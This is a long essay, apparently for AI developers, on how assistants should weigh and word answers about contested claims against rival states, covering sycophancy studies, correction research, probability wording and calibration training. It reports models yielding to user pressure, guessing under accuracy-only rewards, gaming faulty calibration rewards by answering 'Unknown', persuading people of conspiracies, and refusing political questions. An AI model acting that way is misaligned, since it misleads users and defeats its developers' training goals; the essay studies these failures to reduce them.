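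Telling models to resist the user had the same side effect of making them less willing to adopt answers from credible sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users. When the researchers removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. All the questions were general knowledge, so the exact percentages may not carry over to political claims.

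Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested pressure and evidence separately in four small open models and found a similar trade-off. When the user merely suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up between 17% and 74% of their correct answers. When the researchers supplied a reference note supporting the right answer, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors, but only 40% to 56% when the same note began with "I think". Training one Llama model to withstand pressure on a fact-checking test lowered the rate at which it gave up correct answers by 33 percentage points, but also lowered the rate at which it corrected errors after seeing a reference note by 54 points. Training models both to withstand pressure and to accept evidence helped, though every model still failed to improve on both in at least one of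 the four tests.

A user who disputes an answer about a rival state sometimes knows something the assistant doesn't. In mid-2018, for example, a user might have shown an assistant a local government's tender to build a camp in Xinjiang. A model that treated all disagreement as pressure would have repeated that the camps were unconfirmed. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which tests models over several rounds of pushback, tried an instruction that begins "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user." Taken literally, that instruction would make a model skeptical of the tender as well as of the user's opinion.

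Models can also give too much weight to evidence that a user only describes. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models' answers nearly as much as the tool's own output. If a user says that a court record proves something, the assistant should open the record if it can.

### Corrections that readers miss

An assistant may notice a false premise and still fail to correct the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with requests for search terms, study resources or papers that contained false statements from academic tests. About 65% of the answers pushed back somewhere, but typically fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Answers averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three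 contained the pushback, and 29% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Users who claimed to be professors seemed to get blunt corrections less often than those who claimed to be students, so a claim to expertise may matter more here than in the experiments on changed answers.

The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among the English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After reading one, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time, compared with 29% after an indirect correction. The German speakers' figures were almost the same.

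Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, fell significantly only when the answer began with agreement and then corrected the statement indirectly. This may reflect a real difference in how people read corrections, but the study divided 300 people among three languages and four kinds of answer, leaving only about 25 in each group. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others. One small result isn't a good reason to make corrections vaguer in Chinese, though developers should test their wording in each language.

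### Answering under both assumptions

Having the model consider the question with the assumption reversed can reduce the influence of wording on its answer. *SWAY* measures that influence by adding opposite hints to the same question, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case".

score = log₁₀(share agreeing after a hint for the claim ÷ share agreeing after a hint against it)

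A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model agreed ten times as often when the hint favoured the claim. A negative score means the model agreed less often when the hint favoured the claim.

The researchers then gave the models ten worked examples of a five-step method. The model identifies what the user's wording suggests, considers how it would answer if the wording suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had assumed nothing, and gives a final answer. The method lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on debate questions with confident hints from 1.40 to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic was much less reliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout worse.

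The five steps can also make a model overcorrect. Before using them, Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with confident users, and its average score across all hints was slightly negative. With the steps, its score for confident hints was −0.37, so it agreed with a claim less than half as often when the user was sure it was true as when the user was sure it was false. Such a model might cast doubt on the existence of the camps in Xinjiang because the user was sure they existed.

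The method still needs testing on factual claims, because the debate questions had no agreed answers and the models could reply only yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence for and against a claim when the researchers used the method, but they did not check this in other models.

An assistant asked about China's social credit system could draft one answer to "Why does China score its citizens?" and another to "Why do people wrongly think that China scores its citizens?" If the drafts differ on whether the score exists, the question's wording is affecting the assistant's factual claims. The assistant then has to check the evidence, because a compromise between the drafts would also be wrong.

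### A procedure for the whole conversation

These findings support a procedure with four steps, although none of the studies tested all four together.

1. Extract the presupposition. Write down what the question takes for granted, and keep the user's beliefs and credentials separate from any evidence the user offers.
2. Answer the neutral question first. Find out whether the thing happened before explaining why it happened.
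3. If the premise is false or unproven, correct it in the opening sentence, then help with what the user wanted to know. If it is true, just answer the question.
4. When the user objects, check the sources and the reasoning again, but change the answer only for new evidence, a new argument or a mistake found in the check.

Suppose the internet cable to an island fails, and people in the user's country blame Karvelia, an invented rival state. The user asks, "Why did Karvelia cut the cable?" The question assumes that someone cut the cable deliberately and that Karvelia was responsible, so the assistant looks for the cause. It finds that the cable's operator has confirmed the break and that a minister has accused Karvelia without giving evidence. Most earlier breaks in the area were accidents, so the assistant puts the probability that Karvelia cut the cable at 20%. It begins its answer with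 "Nobody has shown that Karvelia cut the cable" and then explains what is known.

The user replies that everyone on the island knows Karvelia did it, and asks whether the assistant is sure. The assistant rereads its sources, finds no mistake and keeps its estimate at 20%. Moving to 50% or 10% would be a reaction to the user's insistence rather than to evidence. The assistant can add that ship movements or the condition of the broken ends would help settle the question.

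In the third message, the user links to a public tracking record and says that a Karvelian survey ship crossed the cable four times in the hour it failed. The assistant opens the record and confirms this. Suppose such a track would appear 40% of the time if Karvelia had cut the cable and 5% of the time if it hadn't. The track is then eight times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. The assistant should change its answer as readily as if it had found the record itself, and say, "This changes my answer. Karvelia probably did cut the cable."

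In the fourth message, the user pushes the other way, saying that a colleague who served in Karvelia's navy insists its ships never do such things, and tells the assistant to take back its "propaganda". The colleague wasn't on the survey ship and would probably defend the navy whether or not it was guilty, so the probability stays at about 67%. But a work order for a survey of that stretch of seabed, dated before the break, would give the ship an innocent reason to be there. If the assistant could confirm that the document was genuine, it should lower the probability again.

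## Wording the answer

An assistant can judge every part of a claim correctly and still give the user the wrong idea through what it puts first or which words it picks. Two AI companies and two governments have written rules relevant to this.

### Who sets the standard

The most detailed public rules for ChatGPT are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). A later version, which OpenAI cited to NPR, tells the assistant to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user may therefore ask ChatGPT to argue Beijing's case, but ChatGPT shouldn't accept that a national score exists just because a question assumes it.

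OpenAI also promises that, in its own products, it will never use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise doesn't cover products that other companies build on the same models. The Spec is a target, usually for up to three months ahead, and OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet it.

Under the Spec, an assistant also must not quietly apply instructions that materially change an answer if doing so would mislead the user, unless the developer has marked the instructions confidential. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a distance in miles, but the assistant may use only metric units. It says that it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, an assistant told to avoid Chinese politics should admit that it can't discuss the subject, because a bland paragraph that looks like a complete answer would mislead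 the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree, and it makes no exception for friendly governments. It calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", and it rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives.

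The constitution lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because everyone understands that the answer is given within the framework of tarot. This exception doesn't let an assistant describe what happens to low scorers in the popular story about social credit. Someone who asks about a falling score thinks the score exists, so they wouldn't understand that the answer only describes a story.

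The US government's rules apply only to language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires these models to be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Vought, who runs the White House budget office, issued the memo to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". National security systems are exempt, though he encourages compliance. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless his office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply it, as the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows.

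An agency that wants more detail may ask the seller how the model responds to contradictory information, whether any training took place abroad, and what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. The last question would reveal whether a developer had adjusted the model for Chinese censors. Read literally, it also covers changes made to comply with California's rules, but it wouldn't reveal changes made to please Washington. Vought doesn't say who decides what is true when a claim accuses the United States, whose government is also the model's buyer.

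China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services in the mainland ban content that harms the nation's image, but they also cover accuracy. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, issued three months later, requires only effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. Neither version specifies what a developer should do when an accurate statement harms the nation's image, as the story of Liu Hu's blacklisting might. The high refusal rates of several Chinese models suggest that some developers have dealt with this conflict by having their models decline to answer.

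### Follow the evidence, present both sides, or decline

These rules leave a developer with three possible aims.

The case for following the evidence is that people who ask factual questions want the facts. It is also easy to hold a company accountable for a verdict. If its assistant says there is no national score and someone finds one, the assistant was wrong. Critics answer that this makes an AI company the judge of disputes between governments, and a biased one, given what Bladon and Bent found about post-training. That worry is reasonable, but the alternatives also require judgements, which can be just as biased and are harder for users to see. Developers must decide which sides to present if the assistant gives balanced answers, or which subjects to avoid if it declines to answer.

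Correcting a myth about a repressive government also draws the accusation that the correction excuses that government. Creemers faced this criticism when he corrected the video about social credit. The criticism is partly right, because a user who hears only that the score is a myth may conclude that the system is harmless, even if every sentence in the answer is true. Anthropic warns against this kind of selective emphasis. The answer should describe the real coercion alongside the correction.

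The remedy needs a limit, though. If an assistant listed China's abuses with every correction in China's favour, fairness would require it to list American abuses whenever it explained that the Pentagon didn't create AIDS. A workable limit is to include only what bears on the user's question. Someone who asks about a falling social credit score wants to know how the Chinese state penalises people, so the answer should mention the court blacklist. It should mention the camps in Xinjiang only if the user asks about repression more widely.

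Some evidence also suggests that correcting one fact does little to change people's opinion of the person or government concerned. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed Americans fact-checks of claims by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. This is only weak evidence about foreign governments, because the study concerned a presidential candidate and the corrections counted against him, whereas here a correction would help the accused government.

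Presenting the sides evenly is most justified when the disagreement is about values or the evidence really is divided. For example, an assistant can't look up how much a society should sacrifice to make debtors pay. Users in rival countries may also trust an assistant more if it can state their government's position fairly.

The main objection is false balance, which means giving two claims equal space when the evidence for them is unequal. Derek Koehler tested its effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Everyone in his experiments saw how many experts on a panel took each side. Those who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts, despite having seen the count. An assistant that wrote "most scholars say there is no score, but others disagree" and then quoted one of each would probably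 have the same effect. False balance also rewards lying, because a government can get half the space in an answer by issuing a denial.

Declining makes most sense in the first hours of a story. An assistant that names the wrong culprit for a massacre repeats the mistake to everyone who asks, possibly while people are deciding whether to retaliate. But declining can also do harm, because the user has already heard the rumour and the assistant may be the only source they would have checked. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. An assistant that declines more often when asked about some governments than others also protects those governments.

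A developer should let a model's aim vary with the question. On social credit, the model should give a verdict on whether a national score exists and explain scholars' reasons for their views on how dangerous the system is. It should decline to guess how many people are blacklisted over something they said, while still discussing the subject.

### What comes first

For most factual questions about a rival state, it works well to give the verdict first, then what is true, then what is unknown and why, and finally how well placed the sources are to know.

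In the NPR test, Meta AI's answer about wounded Ukrainian soldiers in France got the order wrong by giving the story first and raising doubts only in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats". Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they do much for a user who must first scroll through "seven things repeating disinformation".

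The caveat was also about the wrong thing. Meta AI wrote that it couldn't find official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. A reader would take this to mean that the French government hadn't yet commented on a real magazine report, when no such report existed. If the chatbot had looked for the article and failed to find it, a better opening would have been: "I can't confirm this. Posts credit the story to Le Point, but I couldn't find any such article."

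For *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook, Berinsky and Rand showed people headlines labelled true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, people who had seen the labels afterwards were best at telling true headlines from false. This doesn't necessarily favour putting the correction last in an answer, because someone who asks an assistant about a viral story has usually seen it already, so even a correction in the first sentence comes after the story. The experiment also used single headlines, whereas people may stop reading a longer answer before they reach a correction at the end.

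Developers used to worry that stating a myth to deny it would make it more familiar and so more believable. Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. An answer can mention the myth once, clearly marked as false, so that the reader knows what is being corrected, but it shouldn't repeat the myth at length.

An answer should briefly explain why something isn't known, because "nobody has confirmed it" counts for little where reporters can't work freely. The last part should specify which claims each source is reliable on. A court, for example, knows how many names are on its list but is less well placed to tell outsiders whether its judges were fair.

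### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

When the verdict is uncertain, the assistant has to convey both how likely the claim is and how good the evidence behind that estimate is. US intelligence agencies keep these separate under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for their analysis. The 2015 version assigns a fixed probability range to each of seven sets of words. The last column applies them to the invented story of the deputy trade minister, starting from a 10% prior and using reports that are each three times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false.

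| Words in ICD 203 | Range | The minister's execution |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | 1%: one report, then he appears on television |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 10%: no report yet |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 25%: one report |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50%: two independent reports |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 75%: three |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 90%: four |
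| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 96%: five |

Some large changes in probability barely change the wording. The first report makes the execution two and a half times as probable, but the description only goes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

Confidence, in the directive's sense, depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the information and how much is missing. The minister's 25% rests on one anonymous contact, so the next piece of evidence could easily move it to 1% or 50%. A 25% estimate from a year-long investigation with access to the prison would be much harder to shift. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. "Low confidence" sounds like "probably false", though it means the evidence is weak.

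The CIA came close to breaking this rule in January 2025, when it stated "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was "more likely" than a natural one. Headlines reported this as the CIA blaming a laboratory. An assistant can put the likelihood and the confidence in separate sentences: "The CIA thinks a laboratory origin is somewhat more likely than a natural one. It also says that its evidence for this is weak." For the minister, it might write: "This is unlikely, with about a 25% chance of being true. The estimate is based on one exile website that doesn't explain where it got its information, so it could change quickly."

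The scale covers probabilities from 1% to 99%, and many answers don't need it. For example, it is false that every Chinese citizen has a social credit score, and an assistant that called this "highly improbable" would make a settled question sound open.

### How readers take these words

Intelligence agencies adopted fixed probability ranges because their staff disagreed about what ordinary words meant. In 1951, American analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to 80%.

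Defining "likely" in a published table or on a help page does very little, so the number belongs in the sentence that uses the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the ICD 203 words on 924 people for *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers* (2019). Without a guide, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Putting the numbers behind a link or a pop-up made no substantial difference, but putting the range in brackets straight after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the figure to 66%.

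Readers also take strong probability words to be less extreme than the writer meant. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson, 2014), people in 24 countries read sentences from climate reports. They took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. The pattern held across languages, and adding numbers brought readers closer to the intended meanings.

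Two phrases can also express the same probability but push readers in opposite directions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun described a migraine treatment either as having "some possibility" of helping or as "quite uncertain" to help. People attached similar probabilities to the two phrases, but most of those who read the first would have recommended the treatment, compared with about a third of those who read the second. A model could be biased in this way, without changing any estimate, if it wrote that there is "some possibility" Beijing ordered an attack but that it is "quite uncertain" whether Washington ordered a similar one.

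### How well models choose them

Models' wording has been a poor guide to how sure they are. For *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked models the same question repeatedly, counted them as unsure if their answers kept changing, and checked whether their wording was hesitant. By default, the models nearly always answered firmly, even when another attempt would have produced a different answer. When asked to express doubt, they hedged more, but the hedging often didn't match their uncertainty.

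Users can't make up for this by themselves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's trust but were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people could better judge whether the answers were right.

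Who expresses the doubt seems to matter as well. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. First-person hedges made people agree with the tool less and get more answers right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. "I couldn't find the article" may therefore work better than "reports remain unconfirmed", and it describes more exactly what the assistant did.

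All these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may choose words better. But even a model whose wording matches its internal confidence can be wrong about a contested claim. If a myth appeared often enough in its training data, the model might repeat it confidently on every attempt. An assistant should therefore base words like "probably" on evidence it can show the user rather than on confidence acquired in training.

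### Whether corrections change beliefs

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the reasons each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from using facts and evidence.

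That is encouraging, but a conversation of several minutes about a person's own arguments is very different from one short answer, and the effects of short corrections tend to fade. *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested fact-checks in three countries. The fact-checks worked at first, but the benefit had gone by later rounds of the survey. The effect of a brief answer about social credit will probably fade too for many users, so an assistant shouldn't assume that someone it corrected last month still remembers the correction.

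A hesitant or mistaken correction can do harm. In *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's assessment of each. ChatGPT correctly identified most of the false headlines, yet people became no better overall at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it had said it was unsure. This is a strong reason not to hedge about the national score, but a model should still express uncertainty about Covid-19's origin, because there it is accurate.

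The same persuasive ability works for falsehoods. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. Developers who want corrections to last should therefore improve the evidence in them rather than reward the model for changing minds, which would also reward it for convincing people of falsehoods.

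### The social credit question answered

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, and choose the reply that suits them as a group. Those who ask "What happens in China if your social credit score drops?" will include students, people about to move to Shanghai, and people who have only seen the memes. This answer has 124 words:

> China has no national score for citizens that could drop. Some cities have tried points schemes, but by 2021 the surviving ones were voluntary and mostly small. The serious penalties come from blacklists. The main one covers people who courts say have evaded a judgment, often over a debt, and stops them from flying or taking the fastest trains. Critics can end up on it too. The journalist Liu Hu, for example, couldn't buy a plane ticket after losing a defamation case. Nobody outside the government knows how many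 cases like his there are, because official counts don't separate them. The rules and totals come from Chinese courts, which run the list, and the accounts of critics' cases come from the people affected and human rights groups.

Each sentence has a job.

1. *"China has no national score…"* gives the verdict and corrects the question's assumption. The evidence is strong enough to leave out "probably".
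2. *"Some cities…"* explains the word "national". Without it, a user who had read about Rongcheng would think the assistant was wrong. The year shows how old the information is.
3. *"The serious penalties…"* turns to what the user wanted to know, which is how people get into trouble.
4. *"The main one…"* describes the commonest case. "Who courts say" reports the finding without vouching for it.
5. *"Critics can end up on it too…"* keeps the correction from sounding like an acquittal. It names a person, so that the user can look him up, and mentions the lawsuit because the court's ruling was the decisive step.
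6. *"Nobody outside the government knows…"* states the gap and the reason for it. A guess such as "thousands" would have no basis.
7. *"The rules and totals…"* shows how each source is placed to know. In a chat window, links would go beside the individual facts.

If the user wants one sentence, the verdict and the real penalties have to stay:

> China has no national social credit score, but its courts blacklist people for evading judgments, which can stop them flying, and some critics have ended up on that list.

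This version drops the city schemes and the sources. It keeps the critics, because a user who read only about debtors would get too mild a picture.

Another user might write that social credit is all Western propaganda and that China doesn't punish anyone this way. The facts are the same, but the false part of the message is different, so the answer has to contradict something else:

> China has no national social credit score, but its Supreme People's Court publishes rules that bar people on its blacklist from flying or taking the fastest trains. Most of the system has nothing to do with politics, yet some critics have been punished under it. The journalist Liu Hu couldn't buy a plane ticket after losing a defamation case, and officials in the city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for posting a video of an ambulance. Nobody outside the government knows how many such cases there are.

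The answer agrees with the user about the score because the user is right, and it doesn't thank them for raising the point. It then cites the Chinese court's own rules, which someone who distrusts Western reporting can read in the original. It includes the Anqing case because Liu Hu's alone might look like an ordinary lawsuit. A developer can compare the two long answers by giving each to a different reader and asking both readers whether a national score exists, whether the blacklists exist, and whether critics have been on them. If the readers' answers differ, the assistant has adjusted the facts to suit the user.

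## Training models to give calibrated answers

An answer of "unlikely, about 25%" is useful only if about a quarter of the claims the assistant describes this way prove true. The usual way of training models on factual questions makes this calibration harder to achieve.

### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

Much of post-training uses *reinforcement learning*, which makes answers that score well more likely. The simplest score for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly guessing who damaged an internet cable. Guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours guessing. The score also doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds, so "it was certainly Karvelia" and "it may have been Karvelia" score the same.

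Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". On one trivia test, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost all of them, but it was wrong more than three quarters of the time, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. The researchers suggest giving credit for "I don't know" and telling the model how much it will get. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.75, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This discourages guessing, but the user still gets either an unqualified answer or none, and a contested claim usually calls for a probability.

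### A reward for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model give an answer and the probability that the answer is right. They call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

The reward is correctness, which is 1 or 0, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and correctness. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.7² = −0.49. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence therefore averages 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it states 100% confidence instead, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, and averages only 0.40.

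| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average with a 70% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The same holds for any chance of being right. Call that chance p and the stated confidence q.

average reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

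The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p that the answer is right, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by picking the answer most likely to be right.

The formula needs its correctness term because, without it, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would average −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the squared gap alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Models trained with faulty rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

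Doubling the weight of the squared gap also caused problems on some datasets. An honest model then gets an average reward of 2p² − p, where p is its chance of being right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. On one set of questions about supplied documents, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to under 10% on the hard ones.

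### Results on trivia and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 trivia questions that each required information from two particular paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked what it needed. They trained another copy of the model on mathematics.

The table gives accuracy and *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. "Other subjects" are kinds of tests the model did not train on.

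| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Trivia: correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Trivia: RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
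| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the subject used for training. On other subjects, it roughly halved calibration error, while rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since telling the trivia model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

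An error of 21 points is still large, and political claims would be unfamiliar to a model trained on trivia. The RLCR models also sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. A model with this fault could assign a 70% probability to the deputy trade minister being dead and 60% to his being alive.

### Later methods

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains one reason for the remaining error. A newer Qwen model trained with RLCR kept using a few high confidence scores. Between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores a model produces, so a model that rarely gives 30% has few chances to learn when 30% is right. Training the model first on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale improved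 calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For contested claims, those examples should include plenty of answers between 20% and 40%, because thinly sourced stories often belong in that range.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, have the model answer each question several times and use entropy to measure the spread in meaning among its answers. They use questions with known answers to convert the spread into a probability of error, then train the model to state that probability directly. On trivia, this gave a calibration error of 7 points, compared with 16 for a reward based on the Brier score alone. On school mathematics, which the model had not trained on, the figures were 3 and 33. Neither comparison was with full RLCR, which also rewards correctness. The method could do badly on myths. A model that has read about the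 national score thousands of times may describe it on every attempt, and the lack of spread would then count as a sign that the model is right.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list three possible answers with a probability for each. This suits a story like the minister's disappearance, since he could be dead, in prison or ill. In a medical diagnosis test, the lists covered more plausible conditions than three separate answers from an ordinary RLCR model, but the top answer was right less often (43% against 55%).

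The lists did worse on trivia questions with missing paragraphs. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The calibration error of its top answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for the ordinary RLCR model. In the minister's case, a model that did this would give no probability to an explanation that nobody has thought of. A developer could require "something else" as an option, but Puri and colleagues did not test this.

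### What to use when there is no agreed label

Every reward described so far requires someone to mark an answer right or wrong. Nobody can do that for answers about the origin of Covid-19, and if the developer's raters mark those answers anyway, the model learns to predict the raters' opinions. Developers could use four substitutes for this marking.

| Substitute | Example | What supplies the label |
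|---|---|---|
| Component claims | Do Chinese court rules stop judgment defaulters from flying? | A published document |
| Claims settled later | Did the US military run the posts against Chinese vaccines? | Evidence published after the model's training data ends |
| Expert panel | How likely is it that Covid-19 came from a laboratory? | The spread of the experts' estimates |
| Forecasts | Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister? | The event |

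*Component claims* are easy to collect in large numbers. Training on them teaches a model to break a story into parts and look for the document that settles each one. Damani and colleagues made trivia questions harder, and a developer can do the same with component claims by hiding the court rules and showing the model only newspaper articles. The developer still knows the right answer, but the model has to judge how far the articles support the claim.

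However, documents record rules better than practice. The model would correctly learn from them that no Chinese rule provides for blacklisting critics, but Liu Hu still ended up on the list. A model trained mainly on claims that can be checked against documents might also learn to treat any undocumented accusation as false, even though governments don't publish documents about their secret operations.

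*Claims settled later* are the closest to what users ask. The model is given only what was public at the time, and the reward depends on what came out afterwards. The evidence that settled the claim has to be newer than the model's training data. If the training data includes the fact that Nayirah was the ambassador's daughter, the model can recall the outcome without weighing her testimony.

That is hard to guarantee. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 models when their training data ended. The models gave inconsistent dates, so the researchers used the models' release date instead. They also used monthly snapshots of the news rather than ordinary web search, because publishers update old articles and search rankings can reflect later events.

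There are also few such claims, and they are not typical. Of the seven historical stories described earlier, only those about the incubators and the Xinjiang camps were settled within about a year. A recent model could therefore train only on stories that were resolved quickly. If false accusations tend to be resolved faster than true ones, as with reports of executions, the model will learn to doubt accusations too much.

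A single outcome can also penalise a good estimate. In 2021, it would have been reasonable to give the claim about the US vaccine campaign a 10% probability, but that estimate would have scored badly once Reuters published its report. If a model were trained on a few dozen settled claims, chance would strongly affect what it learned, so it makes more sense to keep most of them for testing.

An *expert panel* can supply labels for claims that nobody has settled. If 14 of 20 specialists accept a claim, the developer can use 0.7 as the label, and the model minimizes its squared error by answering 70%. This teaches the model where informed people disagree, which helps with questions such as how dangerous the social credit system is.

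The share of experts who accept a claim can differ from the probability that it is true. Twenty experts who are each 60% sure would all vote yes, giving a label of 100%. Asking experts for probabilities instead of votes fixes this, but all 20 may still have relied on the same report.

The choice of panel can also matter more than the evidence. Suppose 20 American specialists give an accusation against Beijing an average probability of 80%, while 20 specialists at Chinese universities give it 20%. A model trained on the American panel learns to output 80%, and one trained on both panels learns to output 50%, even though the evidence is the same. Recruiting equal numbers from each side doesn't solve the problem, because people who could be punished for contradicting their government may not give honest estimates.

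A better panel would include specialists from countries outside the dispute and people who read the relevant language. They would give their estimates and reasons privately, and estimates from people with good records on settled claims would count for more. If the estimates still divided along national lines, the developer should leave the claim out of training.

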